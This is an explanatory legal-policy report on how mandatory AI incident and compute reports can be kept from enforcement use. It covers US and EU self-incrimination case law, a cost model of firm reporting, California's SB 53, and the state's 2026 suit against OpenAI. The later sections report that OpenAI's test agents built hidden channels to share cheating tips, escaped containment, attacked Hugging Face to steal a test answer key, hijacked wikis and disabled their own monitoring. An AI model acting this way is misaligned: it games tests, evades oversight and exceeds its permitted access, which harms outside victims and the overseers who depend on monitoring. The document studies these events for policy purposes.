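# Confidentiality and enforcement use of mandatory AI compute and incident reports

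## What AI firms report, and how law can limit the use of reports

Under mandatory AI reporting, a government requires the companies that build advanced AI systems, and sometimes the cloud providers that rent them computing power, to send it information it could not easily gather itself. An *incident report* is a developer's notice to an authority that an AI system caused, or came close to causing, serious harm or escaped control. A *compute report* states how much computing power a developer used or owns, or how much a cloud provider sold to a customer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, state laws on the most capable ("frontier") models, require incident reports, as does the European Union's AI Act. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed the public arrangements of 24 countries and found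 that fewer than 30% had a reasonably stable system for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

A regulator wants these reports to be candid because it can warn other developers or fix a bad rule only if the firm explains early and plainly what went wrong. But the regulator, or another part of the same government, can usually also fine the firm or take it to court, and a candid account of a failure is strong evidence against the firm. *Enforcement use* of a report means using it to open, support or decide an investigation, lawsuit, fine or order against the firm that filed it (the *respondent*, statistical offices' term for whoever fills in a return).

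A firm that expects its reports to be used for enforcement has a reason to report less, report later, or not report at all. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, describes similar behavior in cyber insurance, where insurers and policyholders sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and hide forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Firms may also report less to protect trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where concern about exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting.

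### What the reports contain and who receives them

The EU's Code of Practice is a fair guide to what incident reports contain. Developers of general-purpose AI models may sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must report the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective steps and a root cause analysis. The first notice is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and a final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

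Some of these items carry more legal risk for the firm than others. An investigator could often establish dates and damage without the firm's help. The root-cause analysis is riskier because the firm describes its own fault in it, but it is also the part that engineers elsewhere can learn the most from. The early deadline adds to the risk because the firm must give a written account before it fully understands what happened.

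Reports normally go to a public office. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a paper on models that companies use in-house, names California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU AI Office as places to send details too sensitive to publish. Without a legal duty to report, firms had done little to set up such reporting themselves. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Four of the five had agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share threats and vulnerabilities with one another rather than with a government.

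*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a compute reporting scheme in which companies would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their physical and computer security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and hand over safety test results. A 2023 US executive order required reports from developers above a compute threshold and from cloud providers with very large clusters, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

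A compute report of this kind seldom contains an admission of harm, but it can still hurt the firm that files it, because a figure above a legal threshold proves that the firm owed any other duties that apply at that threshold. Governments would also struggle to detect a false report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all relied on figures from the companies, with no independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that firms had disclosed every relevant training run. For now, the quality of compute data therefore depends heavily on firms' willingness to report accurately and completely.

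### The forms of legal limit

A *confidentiality rule* determines who may see a report, but does not by itself limit what they may do with it. The most common such rule is an exemption from public-records law, which lets any citizen request government documents. SB 53, for example, exempts incident reports from California's public-records act. A journalist or competitor who requests a report will be refused, but the agency that holds it can still use it to build a case.

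A statute can go further by limiting sharing between agencies. It might, for instance, let an AI safety office receive incident reports but forbid it to pass them to the attorney general. Such limits apply the principle of *purpose limitation*, under which an authority that collects data for a stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. Statistical offices follow a strict version of this principle. They may use responses only for a *statistical purpose*, which means describing or analysing groups without identifying or acting on any single respondent.

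A *use restriction* limits what people who may see a report can do with it, usually by barring the report from evidence. California, for example, requires drivers to report accidents in which someone is injured but forbids the use of those reports as evidence at trial, a statutory restriction that the US Supreme Court mentioned in a footnote in *California v. Byers* (1971). Such a ban can leave a large gap, because investigators may still use the report as a lead to other evidence, which is called *derivative use*. Suppose a developer reports that a model copied itself to an outside server on 3 March. An investigator who may not show the report to a judge can still demand the server logs for that day and show the judge those. A ban on derivative use would exclude the logs too, unless the investigator could show that he would have obtained them without the report.

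Legislators can also require that reports go to a *separate collector*, a body with no power to punish the reporter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the standard example, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which the space agency NASA collects confidential reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI models in use, takes the aviation analogy further and recommends placing operators, regulators and accident investigators in three different institutions. Without that separation, it argues, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The law also needs to limit what a separate collector can share, because otherwise the enforcement agency could get the reports by asking for them.

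A *safe harbour* is a promise of reduced or no penalty for conduct that the reporter discloses under set conditions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests one that would give AI firms liability protection or "good faith" credit for disclosing near misses. A safe harbour forgives some or all of the conduct, so it is more generous than a use restriction, which still lets the government punish the conduct if it can prove its case from other sources. A single law can combine several of these devices. EU aviation law makes reporting compulsory, removes names and does not punish the reporter, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends something similar for the AI Act.

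### Why the limits usually have to come from statute

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects a "person" from being compelled to be a witness against himself in a criminal case, but courts have held since 1906 that a corporation cannot claim this privilege. A corporation therefore needs a special law to limit the use of its reports against it.

In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the US Supreme Court applied the rule to a man who ran two small companies. Randy Braswell's only fellow directors were his wife and his mother, neither of whom had any authority over the business. A federal grand jury ordered him to produce the companies' books. He conceded that the companies had no privilege, but argued that handing the books over would incriminate him personally, by conceding that they existed and that he had them. The Court said he would have been entitled to try to prove this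 if he had been a sole proprietor, but as the custodian of a corporation's records he had to comply, however small the corporation. The five-justice majority also held that, because he acted for the company, the government could not tell a jury that he personally had produced the records. This judge-made use restriction is very narrow, because it covers only the act of delivery and leaves the contents of the books open to use. *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025) reports that the federal appeals courts disagree about whether the duty to produce company records also binds people who have left the company, which could matter in an industry where researchers change employers often.

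The privilege against self-incrimination gives little protection to records that a regulation requires, even when an individual keeps them. The leading case is *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), about a fruit and vegetable wholesaler under wartime price control. The Office of Price Administration demanded sales records that its own regulation required him to keep. He claimed his privilege but handed them over, and the government prosecuted him for illegal tie-in sales. He objected that the Office had used a customer's name and other leads from his invoices to look for evidence, which is now called derivative use. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction. It reasoned that because Congress could regulate the trade, it could also require records of it, and that such records had "public aspects" that put them outside the privilege.

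The statute in *Shapiro* contained two clauses that could appear to protect people who supplied information. One forbade the Administrator to publish or disclose information that he deemed confidential or that the supplier had asked him to keep confidential. This did not help Shapiro, because the Administrator's own office enforced the price rules. The other clause offered immunity to people who claimed their privilege against self-incrimination, but the majority read it as giving no more protection than the Constitution already gave, which was none for required records. Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, thought this was bad policy as well as bad law. He wrote that businessmen unsure of their protection would withhold their records and make the government sue for them, whereas "Congress sought to produce information, not litigation." A legislature that wants to protect people who report should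 therefore word the protection explicitly enough to rule out the majority's reading.

*Marchetti v. United States* (1968) limits the *Shapiro* rule. The case concerned a federal law that made gamblers register and pay a special tax, at a time when almost everything connected with gambling was a crime and the tax office gave prosecutors lists of registrants. The Supreme Court held that a gambler who claimed his privilege had a complete defence to a charge of failing to register. It distinguished *Shapiro* on three grounds: the law asked Marchetti for new information, not records of a kind he customarily kept; the information had no public aspect; and the duty fell on a "selective group inherently suspect of criminal activities", not on an ordinary regulated trade. But the Court saw no meaningful difference between a duty to keep records for inspection and a duty to file them as well, so the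 *Shapiro* rule can also apply to reports.

In *Marchetti*, the government proposed that the Court uphold the registration duty but forbid prosecutors to use what gamblers disclosed. The justices called the idea attractive in principle but rejected it. They reasoned that Congress had plainly meant prosecutors to have the lists, and that a restriction would require state prosecutors to show in every case that their evidence did not come from the tax records. They left it to Congress to decide whether the restriction was worth that burden.

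A year later, California's highest court went further in a case about a law that required drivers to stop after an accident and give their names. It found that this duty could incriminate a driver at fault, so it upheld the law but barred prosecutors from using the information or any evidence derived from it. The U.S. Supreme Court set that decision aside in *Byers*, holding that the Constitution required no such restriction. Chief Justice Burger, writing for four justices, listed many returns that businesses must file, including those on pollution, working conditions and product contents. He accepted that any of them might become "a link in the chain" of evidence, but held that the mere possibility of incrimination could not defeat the duty to report. Justice Harlan supplied the fifth vote on narrower reasoning.

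Frontier AI developers are a selective group, but their business is lawful and the reporting duty is regulatory, so an incident report is much closer to *Byers* than to *Marchetti*. A root-cause analysis, however, looks more like the fresh testimony in *Marchetti* than like an old invoice. An individual developer working under his own name might use that similarity to claim the privilege against self-incrimination, but a company has no such privilege.

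European law gives companies slightly more protection. In the companion competition cases *Orkem* and *Solvay*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (1989) held that the European Commission may compel a company to supply facts and documents, even if they help to prove an infringement against it. The Commission may not compel answers that might amount to an admission of the infringement, because the Commission must prove the infringement itself. In *Solvay*, the Court therefore struck out three of the Commission's questions and let the rest of the demand stand.

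Individuals have a wider right to silence than companies. Consob, the Italian markets regulator, fined a man known as DB €300,000 for insider dealing and another €50,000 for declining to answer its questions. Italy's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which held in *DB v Consob* (2021) that a natural person may stay silent when the answers might establish their liability for a crime, or for an administrative offence whose penalty is criminal in nature. The right covers both confessions and factual answers that might later support the prosecution, but it does not excuse a refusal to appear for questioning. The Court expressly declined to apply the narrower company rule to individuals.

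An AI company in Europe could thus be made to hand over its logs and dates, but might be able to refuse a question that in effect asked it to admit breaking the law. It is uncertain how far this protection would apply to a standing duty to report incidents, since *Orkem* dealt with specific demands in a competition inquiry. An engineer under personal suspicion has stronger protection than the company. But the European cases, like most of the American ones, are about what the state may compel someone to disclose. They do little to limit how the state uses information that a company was lawfully required to provide, so a company would need legislation to protect it from that use.

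### When it pays a firm to report

A small model helps to show what such an act has to achieve. Suppose that a firm has had an incident which nobody outside knows about. Let *S* be the sanction it would suffer if the authorities built a case, *p* the chance that a report leads to that sanction, and *C* the cost of preparing the report. Let *q* be the chance that the authorities discover an incident the firm has hidden, and *F* the extra penalty for having hidden it. A firm that looks only at expected cost will report if

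*p·S + C < q·(S + F)*

If *C* and *F* are small, this comes down to *p* < *q*: confession must be less likely to bring punishment than concealment is.

In an invented example, the sanction is $50 million, filing a report costs $0.5 million, a report leads to the sanction 40% of the time, and the authorities discover an unreported incident 20% of the time. The penalty for not reporting is $1 million, the maximum for a first violation under the RAISE Act. Reporting then costs the firm an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.5 = $20.5 million, while silence costs 0.2 × (50 + 1) = $10.2 million, so the firm doesn't report. The table compares this case with three ways to get the firm to report, each of which changes one number.

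| Change | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | What the firm does | Cost it expects to bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.5m | $10.2m | Stays silent | $10.2m |
| Use restriction cuts *p* to 0.1 | $5.5m | $10.2m | Reports | $5.5m |
| Penalty for silence rises to $55m | $20.5m | $21.0m | Reports | $20.5m |
| Better detection raises *q* to 0.45 | $20.5m | $22.95m | Reports | $20.5m |

Without a use restriction, the firm prefers to report only if the penalty for not reporting exceeds $52.5 million, which is more than the sanction for the incident itself. If the legislature leaves the penalty at $1 million, the authorities must instead discover just over 40% of hidden incidents. With these figures, a use restriction works if it lowers *p* below about 0.19. An exemption from public-records law does not change *p* when the agency that receives the report also imposes the punishment. A ban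 only on using the report as evidence may lower *p* enough, depending on how easily investigators can rebuild the case from leads in the report.

The last column of the table shows a drawback of the use restriction that the inequality leaves out. The restriction leads the firm to report, but it also cuts the firm's expected loss from an incident from $10.2 million to $5.5 million, so the firm has that much less reason to prevent the next one. Heavier penalties for not reporting and better detection raise the expected loss instead. A defender of use restrictions has to argue that what regulators and other developers learn from the reports prevents more harm than the weaker deterrence allows, and the model can't show whether that is true.

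The calculation also leaves out private lawsuits. Suppose injured customers could win $40 million, with a 40% chance of success if the firm reports the incident and a 20% overall chance if it hides it. Even with the use restriction, the expected cost is now $21.5 million for reporting and $18.2 million for hiding the incident, so the firm again has reason to hide it. A restriction that binds only government agencies can therefore fail because private plaintiffs can still use the report. A firm may also fear bad publicity more than a fine, and a public-records exemption protects against publicity better than any rule of evidence.

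The model also treats reporting as a yes-or-no choice, which it rarely is. A firm can file a short, vague report on time, or stop its own inquiry before it finds the root cause. Either way, it avoids most of *F* and the regulator learns very little. An incomplete report is also much harder to detect than a missing one.

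## State incident-reporting laws and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026, a year ahead of similar laws in New York and Illinois. Its section on incident reports, reproduced in full by the legal database Counsel Stack, limits who may see a report but does not prohibit using it to investigate, sue or fine the developer that filed it. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over a series of safety incidents, and the court papers give the first indication of where those enforcing AI laws get their facts.

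### What SB 53 requires

As passed in 2025, the Act covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is death or bodily injury that results from someone accessing, altering or stealing a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work). The second is death or bodily injury that results from the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's servers without hurting anybody, its developer would probably have to report it only under this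 fourth category, and whether the category applied would be open to dispute.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must report the incident within 24 hours to the appropriate authority, which may be a law enforcement agency.

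A developer can legally file its report on time while disclosing very little. The Office must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies as critical, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The Act does not require the chain of events or root-cause analysis that the EU's Code of Practice requires, and a developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The statement of reasons is probably the most awkward item for the developer, because by giving reasons it concedes that the incident met the legal definition.

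Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The Office must restrict access to "any reports related to internal use" to staff with a specific need to know. That wording may also cover reports of incidents that happened during internal use. But need-to-know is still a confidentiality rule, and a state lawyer preparing a case could argue that he meets it.

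The exemption from the Public Records Act covers incident reports, the internal-use summaries and employees' whistleblower reports. It covers incident reports only if they are "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", so a 24-hour notice to a police force would have to rely on another exemption.

Legislators took one step towards separating the collection of reports from enforcement. An earlier version of the bill, shown beside the final one in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), had developers report to the Attorney General. The final version sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which does not sue AI companies. But the Act also lets the Office pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", and nothing excludes the Attorney General's department from these agencies. The same clause lets the Attorney General pass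 on incident reports, which implies that he may hold some. Before sending a report, either office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Neither has to consider whether developers will be less frank in future reports, and the recipient need not promise anything about how it will use the report. The internal-use summaries are slightly better protected, because the clause does not mention them.

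Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and they can reach $1 million per violation. He can seek them from a large developer that fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own published safety framework. Because of the second ground, an honest incident report can expose a developer to penalties under SB 53 itself. If a developer has published a promise to keep experimental models in a sealed environment and then reports that one got out, the report is evidence that it broke the promise.

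The Act gives the state two ways to learn about incidents that a developer hides. The public may file reports with the Office, which may review them but does not have to. Employees who reasonably believe that their company is breaking the Act, or creating a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, may go directly to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for doing so. In the reporting model above, both channels raise *q*, the chance that the authorities discover a hidden incident.

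SB 53 also lets the Office designate a federal rule whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as SB 53's. A developer that chooses to follow that rule counts as complying with SB 53 to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. The rule need not require developers to send reports to California. Any protection for reports made under it would depend largely on federal law.

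From January 2027, the Office must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because there are so few frontier developers, and a reader who follows the news may recognise an incident from its outline.

### New York, Illinois and the later California bills

New York's RAISE Act gives developers much less time to report incidents. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a report by the trade publication The Paypers. The shorter deadline makes it riskier to put an early account in writing. New York is placing its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and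 often fines them. Developers may reasonably see this recipient of their reports as more of an enforcer than California's disaster agency.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit gives the state a second account of a company's failings, from someone with less reason to play them down. Neither law was in force during the incidents of 2026. The rule in *Shapiro* suggests that state officials may use a required report against the company that files it, unless the state expressly forbids enforcement use.

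California passed more AI legislation in the autumn of 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* mentions two unnamed bills that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed to strengthen AI safeguards, as well as an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) lists two newly enacted laws, SB 1119 on children's use of companion chatbots and SB 867 on toys with chatbots in them. Neither law deals with frontier incident reporting, and neither account indicates that California has added a use restriction to SB 53.

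### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident that led to the lawsuit began inside OpenAI's test systems. The company described it at a security conference in Las Vegas in August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By OpenAI's account, a group of AI models that should have been answering questions about cybersecurity instead set up a hidden message board, which they used throughout May and June to trade ideas for cheating. Eventually they worked out how to reach the internet. Staff noticed the escape and cleaned up the compromised system, but two days later the models broke out again, and nobody at OpenAI noticed.

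In July the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. California says the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, citing Hugging Face's interim technical report, which counted more than 17,000 "attacker actions". They said the agents were trying to steal an answer key to the test they were taking (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2026).

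Hugging Face went public first, announcing an intrusion and saying it suspected an AI agent acting on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI could not have kept the incident to itself for long, because Hugging Face had already found it and was investigating.

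The smaller incidents better test a company's willingness to report, because the company could often choose whether to do so. In early September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as another message board for cheating tips. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of this. It called the episode similar to ones it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behavior. Two days later Fortune (2026) described further findings by independent researchers, including nearly 30 edits by agents to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. They also found more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, where agents were working together on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa.

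OpenAI's argument about the missing standard has some merit. SB 53 does not clearly require a report when agents misuse a teacher's wiki, since nobody was hurt and the link to catastrophe is remote. The earlier escape that staff noticed and cleaned up is a harder case. The agents had built a hidden channel and got around a technical control, which seems to fit the fourth kind of critical incident. They did this during a test, but the test measured cyber skills and was not designed to provoke an escape. OpenAI could argue that hiding notes from staff did not by itself show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but that argument became weaker once the agents had attacked another company.

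On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

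In August, OpenAI had also proposed making SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new costs could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might be necessary anyway. Better monitoring would also produce many more records of failure, and in Quiroz-Gutierrez's account, OpenAI did not ask for any limit on how the state could use them.

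### The states' demands and California's complaint

State attorneys general sought information from OpenAI without waiting for incident reports. California and 15 other states sent a letter demanding that OpenAI preserve its records of the break-in, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026), who had joined the letter earlier that month, announced a subpoena. California opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI said that it looked forward to providing information.

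Bonta sued on 16 November under two laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI broke it by misleading the public about how safely it developed and tested its models and by letting agents enter other people's systems without permission. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues under it that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The state wants the court to order changes at the company, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

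The penalties may be the smaller part of what OpenAI could lose. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each and fined both of the named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than the maximum for a single failure to report under SB 53. A court might count violations quite differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements, and the surrender of profits has no such ceiling. An order that changed how OpenAI trains and tests its models might cost it more than either the penalties or the surrendered profits. OpenAI has already said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

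The opening pages of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* and press accounts of its later pages show where much of the state's material came from.

| Origin | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's publications | Its admission of the July break-in, its promises about monitoring and secure testing, and later findings about weak monitoring |
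| OpenAI's statements to the Attorney General's office | More than 80 losses of control over agents during testing |
| OpenAI's answers to subpoenas | Public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to the state |
| Hugging Face and outside researchers | The first news of the July attack and some of the other incidents |
| Current and former OpenAI employees | A warning that rapid progress could lead to "irreversible loss of control" |

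A few allegations are harder to trace to a source. The state says that OpenAI's agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that a swarm of them gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's critical systems. In the introduction to its complaint, the state attributes such discoveries to "OpenAI and third parties" without saying who found which.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53 about these incidents, or whether the state used any report filed under the Act. The complaint's introduction does not mention the Act, and its title page lists only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. But the Office of Emergency Services could lawfully have passed a report to the Attorney General's department, and investigators could have used it to decide what to ask for. The choice of laws also does not show that Bonta thinks OpenAI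 complied with SB 53. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new* (2026) reports that a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that the company had violated the Act in connection with its GPT-5.3 Codex model, and that OpenAI denied this.

California's lawsuit draws heavily on OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two that Bonta cited against the company. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. That research could only have been a week or two old when Bonta filed. Other developers could learn from either document, much as a regulator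 would hope they could from a good root-cause analysis.

The figure of more than 80 losses of control is a different sort of disclosure, because OpenAI gave it to an enforcer. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* notes that it exceeds both what the company had made public and what outside researchers had found. The complaint does not specify whether OpenAI supplied the number in a briefing, in answer to a subpoena or in some other way. Within weeks it was in a public court filing and in the Attorney General's press statement, where Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That phrase makes the number sound worse than it may be. International Business Times UK points out that the company reported these cases itself, and that they were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. A company that defines "loss of control" broadly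 and counts carefully will report a larger number than one that does neither, and will look worse in headlines as a result.

As far as the public record shows, a use restriction limited to SB 53 reports would have changed little in this case. The state could still have used the blog posts, Hugging Face's account and what the researchers found. A further ban on derivative use would have required Bonta to show that his evidence came from elsewhere, but that would have been easy for the July attack because the victim announced it before OpenAI did. Only a much broader rule, covering anything a developer tells any state office about an incident, would have kept the figure of 80 out of the complaint.

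Such a rule would be difficult to defend. Companies brief attorneys general partly to persuade them not to sue, and a broad restriction would let a company use a briefing to keep damaging facts from being used against it. The public would also have continued to believe there were fewer incidents than OpenAI knew of. Legislators could reasonably protect a required report to a safety office but not a company's dealings with the Attorney General. They would then have to bar the safety office from giving the report to the Attorney General, and SB 53 does not do this.

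### The argument over OpenAI's openness

The state's complaint is partly that OpenAI disclosed too little. Bonta alleges that the company "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to detail all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered his subpoenas with "a smattering" of public material and heavily limited documents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, also puts the alleged obstruction near the centre of the case. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Two months earlier, Fortune had reported that the company denied its lawyers had pressured employees.

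OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem since July. He said the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI developers had recognised. The company denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

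Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI published a lot, including embarrassing material that no law clearly required it to disclose, but it may have held back the detailed list of incidents that an investigator would want most. A company under subpoena has good reason to do this, because it can choose the wording and timing of what it publishes, while a complete list of incidents would show the state how to build its case.

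The claim that California singled out OpenAI matters because other developers have reason to disclose less if the state sued the company that disclosed the most, but reason to prevent serious incidents if it sued the company with the worst one. The facts so far fit either reading. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, and California's was the first state lawsuit over these AI cyberattacks. But neither of those companies was responsible for the attack that had alarmed the public most, and Hugging Face had been the first to make that attack known.

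### What the suit may do to later disclosure

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could have two benefits. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards, and discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow added that court cases against technology companies often do reveal what happened inside them, unless the parties settle first. On this view, enforcement is a more reliable way to get information than waiting for a company to volunteer it.

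Ho's argument is strongest for an incident that the authorities already know about. Discovery can establish how the agents reached Hugging Face and who had noticed the earlier escape. It helps much less with an incident that nobody outside a company suspects, because there is then no lawsuit. Governments need reporting laws for those incidents, and a developer deciding today whether to mention one can see what happened to OpenAI's figure of 80.

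Lawyers and researchers have published little on whether the suit, which was less than three weeks old in early December, will make developers less forthcoming. Any effect will be difficult to isolate because disclosure was already poor. CNA reports that OpenAI and other firms often revealed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A slow disclosure in 2027 would therefore not be good evidence that the suit had discouraged developers from reporting.

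A developer that publishes the results of an internal review gives the state evidence, but one that withholds them may face a charge of obstruction, as OpenAI now does. Developers will probably keep disclosing incidents that left traces on other people's websites, since somebody may find them anyway. The disclosures most at risk are those outsiders couldn't make themselves, such as OpenAI's report that its agents could turn off their monitoring. A developer can quietly avoid the legal risk by not publishing such research or not doing it.

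Federal investigators have begun asking for the same material. After the Hugging Face attack, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an industry-wide investigation. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, and that Anthropic expected the investigation might bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

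The FTC's involvement limits what any state could promise developers, even if Congress leaves the state laws in place. California could amend SB 53 to stop its own Attorney General from using incident reports. But the Act lets the state send those reports to the federal government without conditions, and a state legislature has little control over what a federal agency does with them. Even if California shared no reports, the FTC could still demand the logs, emails and internal reviews from the developer.

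## Two US bills of 2026 that treat incident reports in opposite ways

Congress could limit the use of incident reports far more effectively than a state can, because a federal statute can bind federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs at once. Two bills introduced in the House in the summer of 2026 would use that power differently. A bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have developers report incidents to the Department of Commerce and would bar governments from using what they report to punish them. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would also have reports go to Commerce, but would let state attorneys general obtain copies and sue.

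### The two texts

Moran's House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and developers it covers. A covered developer would have to report if a model tried to evade human oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to other systems, or if somebody stole its weights. Dangerous capabilities, such as serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, would also have to be reported, as would near misses in which only luck prevented an incident. The report would have to give the date of discovery and any known or suspected safeguard failure, and the developer would have to send supplements as it learned more. This is much closer to a root-cause analysis than California's "short and plain statement" is.

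The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, borrows heavily from SB 53, including its need-to-know rule for staff who handle reports. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the reports. It would also count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical incident, closing a gap in SB 53, which counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured.

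| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Public-records requests | Reports exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws | No exemption for incident reports |
| Evidence and discovery | Barred in civil, criminal and administrative cases against the developer | No limit |
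| Enforcement use | Forbidden to federal, state and local governments, with exceptions | No limit |
| State attorneys general | No right to receive reports | May opt in to receive reports, and may then sue |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |
| State incident-reporting laws | Left in place | Overridden |

The evidence rule in Moran's bill, which resembles one in the federal statute on cyber incident reports, binds private plaintiffs as well as governments. In the reporting model above, private lawsuits could undo the effect of a restriction that bound only the government. Under the bill, sending a document to Commerce also doesn't waive a developer's trade-secret protection or attorney-client privilege.

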